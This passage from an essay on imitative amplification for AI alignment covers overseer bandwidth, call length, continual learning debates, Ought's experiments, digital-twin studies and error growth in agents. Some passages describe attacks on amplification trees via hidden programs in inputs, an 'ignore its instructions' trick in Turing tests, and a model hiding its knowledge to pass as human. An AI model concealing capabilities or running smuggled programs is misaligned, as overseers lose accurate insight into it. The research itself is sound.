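The low-bandwidth version of the breakfast example might begin with "Does [1] support [2]?", where the numbers point to text that H hasn't opened. H could ask what kind of claim [2] is, learn that it is a causal claim, and then ask whether [1] rules out other causes. This works if H has a general procedure for checking causal claims. But H never sees the words "breakfast" and "school" together, so H won't be reminded that a flu outbreak can distort a year's attendance figures.

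Ought describes a more thorough version called meta-execution, in which a separate tree of copies decides each action that H would otherwise have chosen alone in a moment. Even the question is split into a first word and a pointer to the rest.

The loss of context is partly deliberate. Christiano's defence against attacks requires each subquestion to be simpler, by his measure, than the question above it. He calculates in *universality and security amplification* that if each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion must leave out about five bits about its parent. A copy that tried to guess the parent question could then give no candidate more than a 1 in 32 chance. But a person often needs to know the parent question to understand an ambiguous subquestion, as with "the schools that lost". The rule that protects copies from manipulation therefore makes understanding and judgement harder.

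Saunders concluded that "AI learns to reason from humans" no longer describes the low-bandwidth version well. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn that explicit reasoning from them. A faithful copy of H's ordinary thinking would help little, because H couldn't use most of that thinking in this version either.

Copies may be able to do some of what H does by a different method. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends this by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. The argument continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that copies could identify the picture by following the same claims upwards, a method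 nothing like the way H recognises a cat.

Small inputs may not guarantee safety. Eric Langlois won $3,000 from the *Prize for probable problems* for arguing that a system built from such steps could probably run any program hidden in its input, even if no single copy saw anything harmful. Attackers do something similar on ordinary computers when they chain together harmless fragments of existing code. Saunders added that copies that see very little may also find it harder to detect these inputs, so the limit that makes each copy more secure may make the whole system less secure.

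Hubinger thinks amplification generally needs high-bandwidth overseers and is sceptical that low-bandwidth ones can do much. Saunders, by contrast, understood Christiano to think the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work, and became more nervous about the approach as a result. Christiano also saw some hope for the high-bandwidth version if developers could make the trained model safe by other means, such as training for the worst case.

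Christiano was unsure how much of H's thinking could be made explicit. Assuming that amplification works well, he gave about a 50% chance that it would rest on a core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that the core would be messy and learned from humans. If people understand the core, developers could write down how to split questions and judge answers, and check H′ against those rules. Otherwise, H′ would have to learn both skills from H's example.

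## Is short deliberation easier to imitate than long work?

How well H′ can learn to imitate H depends partly on the horizon, which is the time H gets for each call. The horizon is fifteen minutes in the breakfast case, but developers could allow an hour, a day or several weeks. With a longer horizon, H can read more of the report, pursue a hunch and learn from failed attempts, but H′ then has to reproduce all of that.

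### The case for short calls

Hubinger thinks that imitating human language, including any embedded pictures and videos, will probably give a rich enough training signal for general decision-making and other mainly intellectual tasks, but not for fine motor control. Hubinger was asking whether developers could afford to train this way, but the contrast also matters for fidelity. A person might think for several minutes and then write "Yes, by three points." A model can match that answer exactly, but it can't exactly match the continuous forces of a hand movement.

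Language leaves out most of the thinking behind it. If H works for a week and hands in one paragraph, the model learns only from the paragraph. With short calls, H has to stop every few minutes and write down whatever the next worker needs, so more of the reasoning ends up in the training data.

Short calls also yield more examples. A thousand hours of H's time gives 4,000 fifteen-minute examples but only 125 eight-hour ones. Yudkowsky understood this to be why Christiano's proposal limited each simulated person to a day, since developers couldn't collect enough month-long examples.

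Having 4,000 fifteen-minute records instead of 125 eight-hour ones gives little advantage by itself. Foster and colleagues proved an upper bound on the chance that a copy departs from its expert at any point in a record, and that bound is inversely proportional to the number of records. With 4,000 records, the bound is 32 times lower for each call, but the copy needs 32 short calls to fill the same eight hours, so the gain cancels out. Short records are better only if fifteen minutes of H's behaviour follows a simpler policy than a whole day does, or if 4,000 starting points cover more kinds of question than 125, both of which seem likely.

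The gain from limiting drift is easier to see. Suppose H makes four decisions per quarter-hour, and the copy gets each one wrong with probability ε in situations that H would reach. An eight-hour day has 128 decisions, so the quadratic ceiling on the copy's extra errors is 128²ε, or 16,384ε. If the day is split into 32 quarter-hour calls, each has a ceiling of 16ε, for a total of 512ε. The lower total assumes that every call starts from a question H might have asked.

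The copy may have to reproduce even less than fifteen minutes of continuous thought. Ought considered pausing H's clock while H waits for a subanswer, but that would give H extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the limit. Ought preferred to have a different worker take over after each subquestion, with only the written notes to go on. Anything the first worker thought but didn't write down is then lost, so a copy of H never has to learn it.

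Finally, H changes very little in fifteen minutes. Over several months, H might learn a new branch of statistics and become a better judge of evidence. Copying someone who improves like that may be a different kind of problem.

### What a frozen copy can't learn

*Continual learning* means a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines it. The essay describes a growing sense that the gap between people and AI is among the widest here. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. The argument uses a program that learns to play the video game Breakout:

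1. The program starts by playing at random and improves over a million rounds of practice. Practice changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
2. A second model, built like a language model, trains to predict what the program does throughout this process.
3. Training ends, and the second model's weights stop changing.
4. To go on matching the program, the second model must reproduce the effects of millions of further weight changes, using only temporary activity in a network whose own weights are fixed.

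Byrnes considers the last step impossible in practice, because the only realistic way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out. A developer who does that is running a learning algorithm rather than an imitation of one.

Byrnes thinks the same holds for people. A language model can capture how someone works things out over seconds, but not how someone masters an unfamiliar subject over weeks and months. H's fifteen minutes fall between these timescales.

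To show why, Byrnes imagines that developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a language model's training data. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read while answering. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the ideas in them. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who already understands matrices, matrix multiplication and much else. A person would find that sentence easy after weeks of study, but the model's weights never change, so it still has only a beginner's knowledge when it processes the textbooks to produce each token.

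#### Notes, long contexts and weight updates

One commenter replied that the model could write notes to itself. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps can build on each other before the model produces the next token. But the model's output becomes part of its input, so a conclusion written out from the last layer can go back in at the first. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations suited to its own early layers.

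Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and the notes would only be more text of the same kind. Even if someone could carry their finished notes back in time, their younger self would still need weeks of study. The commenter accepted that current models were bad at this, but thought further scaling might be enough. They also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra.

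Another commenter thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one pass, a transformer can carry out only about as many successive learning steps as it has layers, however developers train it. A design that carried information from one token to the next inside the network might not have this limit.

A third commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample, because a model trained on a teacher program's learning history appeared to outperform the teacher. Byrnes proposed a stricter test, in which developers would cut off the history well before the teacher reached its best play, then check whether the model went on to beat every score in it. The commenter conceded that the graph they had cited didn't show this, though they thought other results in the paper might still count.

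Updating the weights is the most direct remedy, but an update may store facts without making them usable. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and language models a made-up ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always naming the two people in the same order. The test included reversed statements and comparisons between people further apart.

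| Learner | Accuracy, Einstein above Presley | Accuracy, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| People who had learned the statements | 90% | 86% |
| Models trained further on the statements | 79% | 73% |

The trained models remembered every statement they had seen but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Models that had the statements in their context window did better, though still worse than people overall. The most successful people had turned the facts into a single ranking without being told to. Models could match them only when the researchers supplied such a ranking. All three models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the measured gap is out of date. The experiment still shows that a learner can memorize every example and miss the structure that makes them useful.

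#### Evidence from AI mathematics

Byrnes supported the argument by observing that mathematicians hadn't seen language models produce useful new conceptual frameworks. Models can still solve hard problems without inventing such frameworks. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models weren't repeating solutions they had seen. But contestants can solve them with ideas they already know, so the result doesn't show whether models can invent concepts.

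The result is also weak evidence about imitation. Leading language models first learn to predict text and are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so developers of imitative amplification can't assume that imitation alone would have produced the same abilities. Byrnes also doubts that reinforcement learning can teach a model to learn continually. The contest had two sessions of four and a half hours, so it doesn't test learning over months.

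### The AlphaZero test

Byrnes had developed these ideas in a debate with the researcher Cole Wyeth, who published an alignment proposal in 2025. In Wyeth's plan, a "principal" takes advice from a slightly smarter AI advisor, under rules meant to guarantee that the advice won't harm the principal by the principal's own standards. The plan includes distillation by imitation and relies on imitation being safe.

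Byrnes objected that this step would be "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities", because people keep learning and their copies would not. Wyeth answered that a good enough imitation of a human should learn too, because humans do.

To make the disagreement concrete, Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself:

- Train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop.
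- Train an ordinary network on a full record of how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500.
- Freeze the network and ask it to continue the improvement until it plays at 3500, far beyond any human.

Byrnes was sure this would fail. Gwern Branwen thought Byrnes overestimated the difficulty of building search into a neural network. In Branwen's version, which uses Go, a language model writes out the board with an estimated value for each of its 361 points, explores likely moves in text, and corrects the estimates. It then updates its weights to predict the corrected board. Byrnes largely accepted that this could work, but the method changes the weights, which isn't allowed in the test.

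Wyeth at first agreed the network would fail, but thought better imitation methods could still copy how people develop new scientific ideas over millions of seconds. Byrnes asked what made people easier to copy than AlphaZero. Wyeth then said a future imitator could pass the chess test too, if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero does.

Wyeth and Byrnes turned out to have different things in mind. Wyeth's imitator would start with a strong learning algorithm. Training on human behaviour would adjust that algorithm until it learned as a person does, and the imitator's weights could keep changing afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if developers had already written down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, because imitation would then only have to select it from that family.

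Byrnes also warned that further learning can undo what imitation achieved. For example, a Pac-Man program that copies players who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then trains to raise its score. Wyeth answered that the copy shouldn't train for any new goal and should learn only as the person would have learned.

Byrnes asked why, if such a copy were possible, we shouldn't just run a million copies of a trusted adult at a hundred times normal speed and skip the rest of the plan. Wyeth replied that faithfully imitating someone for a thousand years could be very hard. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct copy would do. Many shorter simulations in parallel would be powerful, but Wyeth expected them to be much less capable than other methods. So Wyeth, who hoped to copy human learning, also wanted to limit how long each copy ran.

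Amplification avoids part of Byrnes's objection. H′ doesn't have to learn for months, because training updates M's weights in every round. A method that the tree discovers in round 40 can enter M's training data and be available in round 41. But H or H′ still has to ask sensible questions about that method and judge answers that depend on it, with only fifteen minutes to understand it.

### Workers who live for one day

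Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty in 2018. He imagined that each worker in the tree exists for a single day. The workers start out knowing arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by evening, but then they stop, and new ones start from arithmetic again. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization.

Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. The method uses the information in the table without writing it out. It was already dated in 2018, but Yudkowsky wanted an invention with no everyday equivalent. Someone can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but no such comparison would let a person who doesn't know calculus design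 this method.

The only way Yudkowsky could see for the workers to succeed was to follow the steps of a powerful program that none of them understood. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Their good intentions would then not affect the result, for the same reason as in the Chinese Room. He also understood that the first copies might be less clever than an average person, and doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

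Christiano proposed running the experiment, though not on this exact task, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Christiano still expected to manage tasks that looked even harder, but wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely which tasks should turn out to be impossible before choosing one.

Two further arguments favor short calls. First, the workers needn't start from arithmetic. Hubinger points out that only the people who supply the training data have to be able to break hard tasks down, and developers can choose and train them. A tree of mathematicians would already know calculus, and the difficulty would return only when the work needed a concept that none of them had. Second, someone who spends ten years on a problem also divides it into parts and handles them one at a time. But that person's understanding grows from one part to the next, while a new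 worker has only the notes.

The one-day worker, much like Byrnes's frozen model with its shelf of textbooks, can therefore read everything earlier workers wrote down but has no time to absorb it.

A short horizon does help with another of Yudkowsky's objections, that copying someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. H can display far fewer abilities in fifteen minutes than in a month, so the copy has less to master. But the copy may still have to hold back abilities that H lacks. A model that has read the whole internet knows linear algebra, and if H doesn't, an exact copy has to get stuck where H would. Yudkowsky thought that only a very powerful AI could copy even one day of an ordinary person's thinking well enough for the copies to stay intelligent and well-meaning inside an enormous bureaucracy.

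### Ought's experiments with short-lived workers

Ought used real people to test the division of work, so copying errors couldn't affect the results. Any failure came from the task, the workers or the way they split the work.

| Year | Task | Limit on each worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Usually 90 seconds per piece of work | Groups solved a few of the questions they tried in one-hour sessions |
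| 2018 | Programming puzzles from the website Project Euler | 10 minutes per person | 4 of 40 solved |
| 2020 | Judging claims about film reviews | One step of an argument, with short quotations | 69% of claims judged correctly, with cut-offs chosen afterwards |

Ought (2018) ran seven sessions on the SAT questions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They worked in a tree much like H's, using an app called Mosaic that passed questions down and answers up. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

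The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the task harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This is easier on the worker but helps an imitator less, because someone can think for half an hour about 400 characters and leave no record of much of that work.

The programming experiment, called Relay, used a chain instead of a tree. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then left their code and notes for the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts, about 47 hours of work. Only 25 of the 40 puzzles had five or more attempts. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

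The longest chain had 41 people, who spent almost seven hours on one puzzle and failed. One line of the code was wrong, and nobody could find it in their ten minutes. The sensitivity α, in the notation used for trees, was close to 1 at every handover because each person built on the faulty line. A participant recalled that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes, which could take the full ten minutes to read. Progress was best when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the whole puzzle.

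Relay can't show how much of the failure came from splitting the work, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone and many were new to the format. Ought called both 2018 projects exploratory and said that dividing up thought had been neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the organization switched from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of other people's work. This made the experiments easier to interpret but moved them away from imitative amplification, where H has to produce the answer. Judging an expert's argument is closer to H's job in the approval-based version.

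This change led to the film-review experiment of 2020, in which Ought collected 2,722 judgments and compared three conditions. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With the best cut-offs for each condition, accuracy was 65% when judges saw the claim with quotations and 69% when the argument had a further level of subclaims. This difference is too small to show that the extra level helped. The results also depended heavily on the cut-offs, and another reasonable choice lowered the 69% to 59%.

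Many of the mistakes came from the lack of context. One claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was false because the reviewer had used "kids" and "brats" to mean immature adults. Remarks throughout the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but no short quotation did. With one choice of cut-offs, the method accepted nine false claims, and for eight of them the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. It also rejected twelve true claims. For half of them the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when the tone of a whole paragraph showed that the reviewer liked the film.

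A claim was rejected if judges rejected any one of its steps, which made true claims more likely to fail. The deeper trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges wrongly rejected each sound step 19% of the time, independently, only about 41% of true claims would survive, which is close to the 10 out of 24 that Ought found. So a moderate error rate per step can produce a high error rate in the final answer, even when every worker is a real person.

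### Shorter calls, larger trees

Shortening the horizon lowers the per-call error ε, but the tree then needs more calls to do the same work. Whether the final answer improves depends mostly on α, the chance that a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it.

Suppose H can answer a question with one-hour calls in a tree of depth 2, where each call above the bottom asks three subquestions, and a copy of H gets 2% of these calls wrong. With quarter-hour calls, the copy gets only 0.5% wrong, but H needs two more levels to split the work finely enough. These figures assume that errors are independent and never cancel out.

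| | One-hour calls | Quarter-hour calls |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 4 |
| Number of calls | 13 | 121 |
| Total working time | 13 hours | 30 hours |
| Error per call, ε | 2% | 0.5% |
| Error in the final answer if α = 0.2 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Error in the final answer if α = 0.8 | 17% | 24% |

When α is 0.2, most wrong subanswers do no harm, and shorter calls cut the final error by more than two-thirds. When α is 0.8, errors grow at each level up, and the two extra levels add more error than the better copying removes. The final error is roughly ε × (1 + bα + … + (bα)ᵈ), so quarter-hour calls lower it only if they reduce ε by a factor of more than 1.2 when α is 0.2, or more than 6 when α is 0.8.

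The table counts only copying errors, but Ought's experiments suggest that a tight time limit also makes H worse at the job. Suppose H gets a further 1.5% of calls wrong when given a quarter of an hour instead of an hour. A faithful copy reproduces those mistakes, so 2% of the short calls now go wrong once copying errors are included, the same share as for one-hour calls. Even with α = 0.2, the final error then rises from 1.1% to 4.5%, which is worse than the 3.9% from the smaller tree.

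## What do experiments show about copying people and about recursive calls?

The examples so far have mostly used invented values for the per-call error ε and the sensitivity α. Experiments can replace some of these with measurements. Researchers have tested how well a language model can answer as a particular person would, how errors build up over many steps, and whether a model does better when it can call copies of itself.

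### Answering for a particular person

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a "digital twin" as a model that must use one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

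The people and their twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes. The twins chose the same option as the person 68.85% of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 0.71.

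Normalizing is reasonable because no copy can predict an answer that the person changes at random. But it has the same flaw as counting identical outputs, because a twin that always gives the person's most common answer can score above 1, higher than a perfect copy would.

The raw figures also put a lower limit on total variation distance. If a person's two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, a perfect copy would match the person 81.25% of the time. The twins fell 12.4 points short, so the total variation distance between their answers and the person's was at least 0.124 on average. If every call in the thirteen-call breakfast tree had that distance, the copies would match what H would have done on all thirteen calls at most 18% of the time. However, the survey questions were about opinions, and how H reads an attendance figure should be easier to copy.

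The interviews helped less with choices about money. In five economic games with real payments, people's choices correlated 0.99 with their own choices two weeks later, but only 0.66 with their twins' choices. The interview twins' average error was no lower than that of the demographic twins. In five psychology experiments, the twins reproduced the same four results as the people, but with exaggerated effects, including one that was nine times as large.

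A revised version of the study by Park and colleagues lists 83% for twins based on interviews, 82% for twins based on survey answers and 86% for twins based on both.

#### How much of this is about the person?

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Its digital twins, which are models that imitate individual participants, predicted people's answers with 71.72% accuracy. That is 87.67% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when they retook the questions. Training a model on 500 examples did slightly worse (69.61%) than putting a person's answers in the prompt.

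Such scores are less impressive when compared with those of a model that knows nothing about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They scored each twin as one minus the distance between its answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

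| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model plus 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model plus over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

About 88% of the twins' improvement over random choice came from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer. The correlation measures whether someone who reports more worry than most about, say, hiring algorithms has a twin that also reports more worry than most. It was only 0.197, so the twins' answers barely reflected the differences between people. Peng and colleagues didn't adjust for how consistently people answer, so some of the shortfall may come from people changing their answers.

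Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they compared each person with their twin across many questions. A twin can do well on that test just by giving popular answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also concludes that richer descriptions of a person do not make a model faithful to that individual.

This is a problem for imitative amplification if developers chose H for unusual skills or standards, because a model that copies an average person would lose them. But the twins learned from interviews and questionnaires, whereas H′ would learn from thousands of records of H's subquestions and judgements, which these studies didn't collect. The twins copied answers and choices, but the studies didn't test whether they could reproduce the reasoning behind them.

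### Passing for a person in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange text messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked it 36% of the time without those instructions, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

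Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. A perfect copy of the human participants would have been chosen 50% of the time. GPT-4.5's conversations therefore differed detectably from real ones, since interrogators would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict.

The interrogators who did best made strange remarks or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. Verdicts that mentioned a witness's lack of knowledge were also among the most accurate. To pass as human, a model has to hide much of what it knows, just as a faithful copy of H has to get stuck where H would.

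*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar test in Finnish. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the passing standard the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to show that judges do no better than guessing.

Both tests covered a few minutes of conversation. Jones and Bergen's model played an invented character, so there was no real person whose self-consistency it could be compared with. Someone can also chat convincingly without being able to split a question about a 300-page report into smaller ones.

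### Errors over a long run of steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

If every step succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects an error, the number of steps a model can finish with probability s is ln s/ln p. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore allow much longer tasks. A model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at p = 99% and 693 steps at p = 99.9%.

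Real models did worse over many steps than their first steps suggested. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps. Its error rate rose during the run. A constant rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce the same result.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text with many mistakes will probably contain more.

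H′ could have the same problem, since its training also rewards the likeliest continuation.

#### What changed with newer models

Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct answers, or that earlier turns may influence them less because their old reasoning is no longer in the prompt. Only the second explanation would apply to a model trained purely by imitation. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also helped models that don't reason first, which favours short, isolated calls.

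Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models answering without written reasoning managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a tree of 2,047 calls would have no errors about 81% of the time. But H's work is much less mechanical than looking up numbers and adding them.

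In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of damage an early error can do. They gave models chains of software tools to call. Each tool returned a number, and whether it was odd or even determined which tool to call next. In one condition the researchers supplied a correct history before each step, and in the other the model continued from its own history.

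| Model, on chains of six calls | Steps correct with a correct history | Steps correct with its own history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 18% |
| ALLaM-2-7B | 48% | 15% |

Both models' accuracy fell by more than two-thirds because of their own earlier mistakes. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, made no errors in 298 steps.

Most of the loss came from the design of the task. The correct numbers depended on constants that the models never saw, so a model couldn't recover after one wrong call (in the tree's terms, α was 1). The researchers then rescored each step by whether it was right given the number the model actually had. Accuracy after an error was then only about 15% lower for Llama and 32% lower for ALLaM, with wide margins of uncertainty. The models were mostly passing on a wrong number, and only partly getting worse at the task itself. For H′, checking subanswers would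 help keep wrong numbers from being passed on, and training on transcripts that had gone wrong would help with the drop in accuracy.

Capable 2026 models can therefore complete simple chains that many models failed a year or two earlier. MAKER completed more than a million steps using a small model, with voting on every move. Neither result gives an error rate for work that has no fixed rule.

### Is there a constant failure rate?

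In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed agents' results on longer and more realistic tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, had tested the agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a person needed to do the task explained the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve.

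On this model, each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord took this pattern to suggest that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. In a tree, that would mean a high α.

People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that doesn't follow from Ord's rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.) People may be better at correcting earlier errors, or the average may combine people of very different ability.

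Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the curve

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

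The difference is large for both very long and very short tasks. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises its success on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%, but shortens the longest task it can complete 99% of the time from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better and puts the 99% limit about twenty times higher than this one. Developers therefore can't use these data to determine how small ε would be for short calls.

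#### Why the curve can mislead

The average failure rate across many tasks can fall over time even if the rate within each task stays constant. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5% per minute. After half an hour, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is 1.6% per minute.

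Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't show whether the failure rate is constant during a task, however precisely researchers measure the curve. Running the same task several times gives more information. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one run of a 60-minute task does. If the rate rises during a task, both short runs should succeed more often than the one long run.

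In averages from METR's data that Zhao converts to this scale, succeeding at two tasks of equal length was about as likely as succeeding at one task roughly 1.5 times as long. With a constant failure rate, the single task would be twice as long, so this suggests that the rate rises. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's tests reject a constant or falling rate under several assumptions. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao warns that the same pattern would appear if human time were a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI.

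Experiments that lengthen the same task avoid this difficulty, and some find a rising error rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested GPT-4o on rearrangement puzzles and found that accuracy fell below 50% at about 22 steps, and that errors built up faster than a constant rate would explain.

### Models that call copies of themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system that works much like the breakfast tree. It stores a long text outside the model and at first gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to inspect the text and can pass pieces of it to other model calls.

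The researchers varied how deep the calls could go. At depth 0 the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can call others. The table shows scores out of 100 on four tests: answering questions about a large body of code (CodeQA), finding facts in 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), classifying and counting nearly every entry in a long list (OOLONG), and comparing nearly every pair of entries (OOLONG-Pairs). The last column shows the cost per question, averaged over the four tests.

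| Model | Depth allowed | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 | $0.4 |
| | 1 | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 | $0.5 |
| | 2 | 66 | 92 | 57 | 66 | $0.5 |
| | 3 | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 | $0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 66 | 46 | 44 | 17 | $0.8 |
| | 1 | 56 | 45 | 48 | 23 | $0.8 |
| | 2 | 54 | 68 | 26 | 19 | $1.4 |
| | 3 | 44 | 69 | 32 | 21 | $1.3 |

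GPT-5's average score rose from 56 at depth 0 to 71 at depth 3, while Qwen3-Coder's fell from 43 to 41. Zhang and colleagues blame Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding mistakes. A mistake can make a call fail, and deeper trees have more calls that can fail. This fits the idea that depth helps only when calls are reliable enough. But we can't estimate α from the table, because the depth is only a limit and a run may not use all of it. GPT-5 also delegated to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, rather than to exact copies of itself.

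Splitting the problem well mattered a great deal. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursive calls, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to divide the work. Without the hints, recursion cut its score on the mathematics problems from 26% to 5.6%. This supports treating the way H splits questions as one of the more important parts of H's work to copy faithfully.

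#### Attempts to repeat the result

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the same system with two other models on two tests, OOLONG and finding a single phrase in a long text.

| Model and test | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding a phrase | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, finding a phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
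| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

DeepSeek's average time to find a phrase rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, the model had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but it replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

Wang used only 20 questions per condition and ran each condition once, so the drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is misleading, because it found the answers but wrote them in the wrong format. The losses from adding any recursion are more convincing, especially Kimi's on OOLONG.

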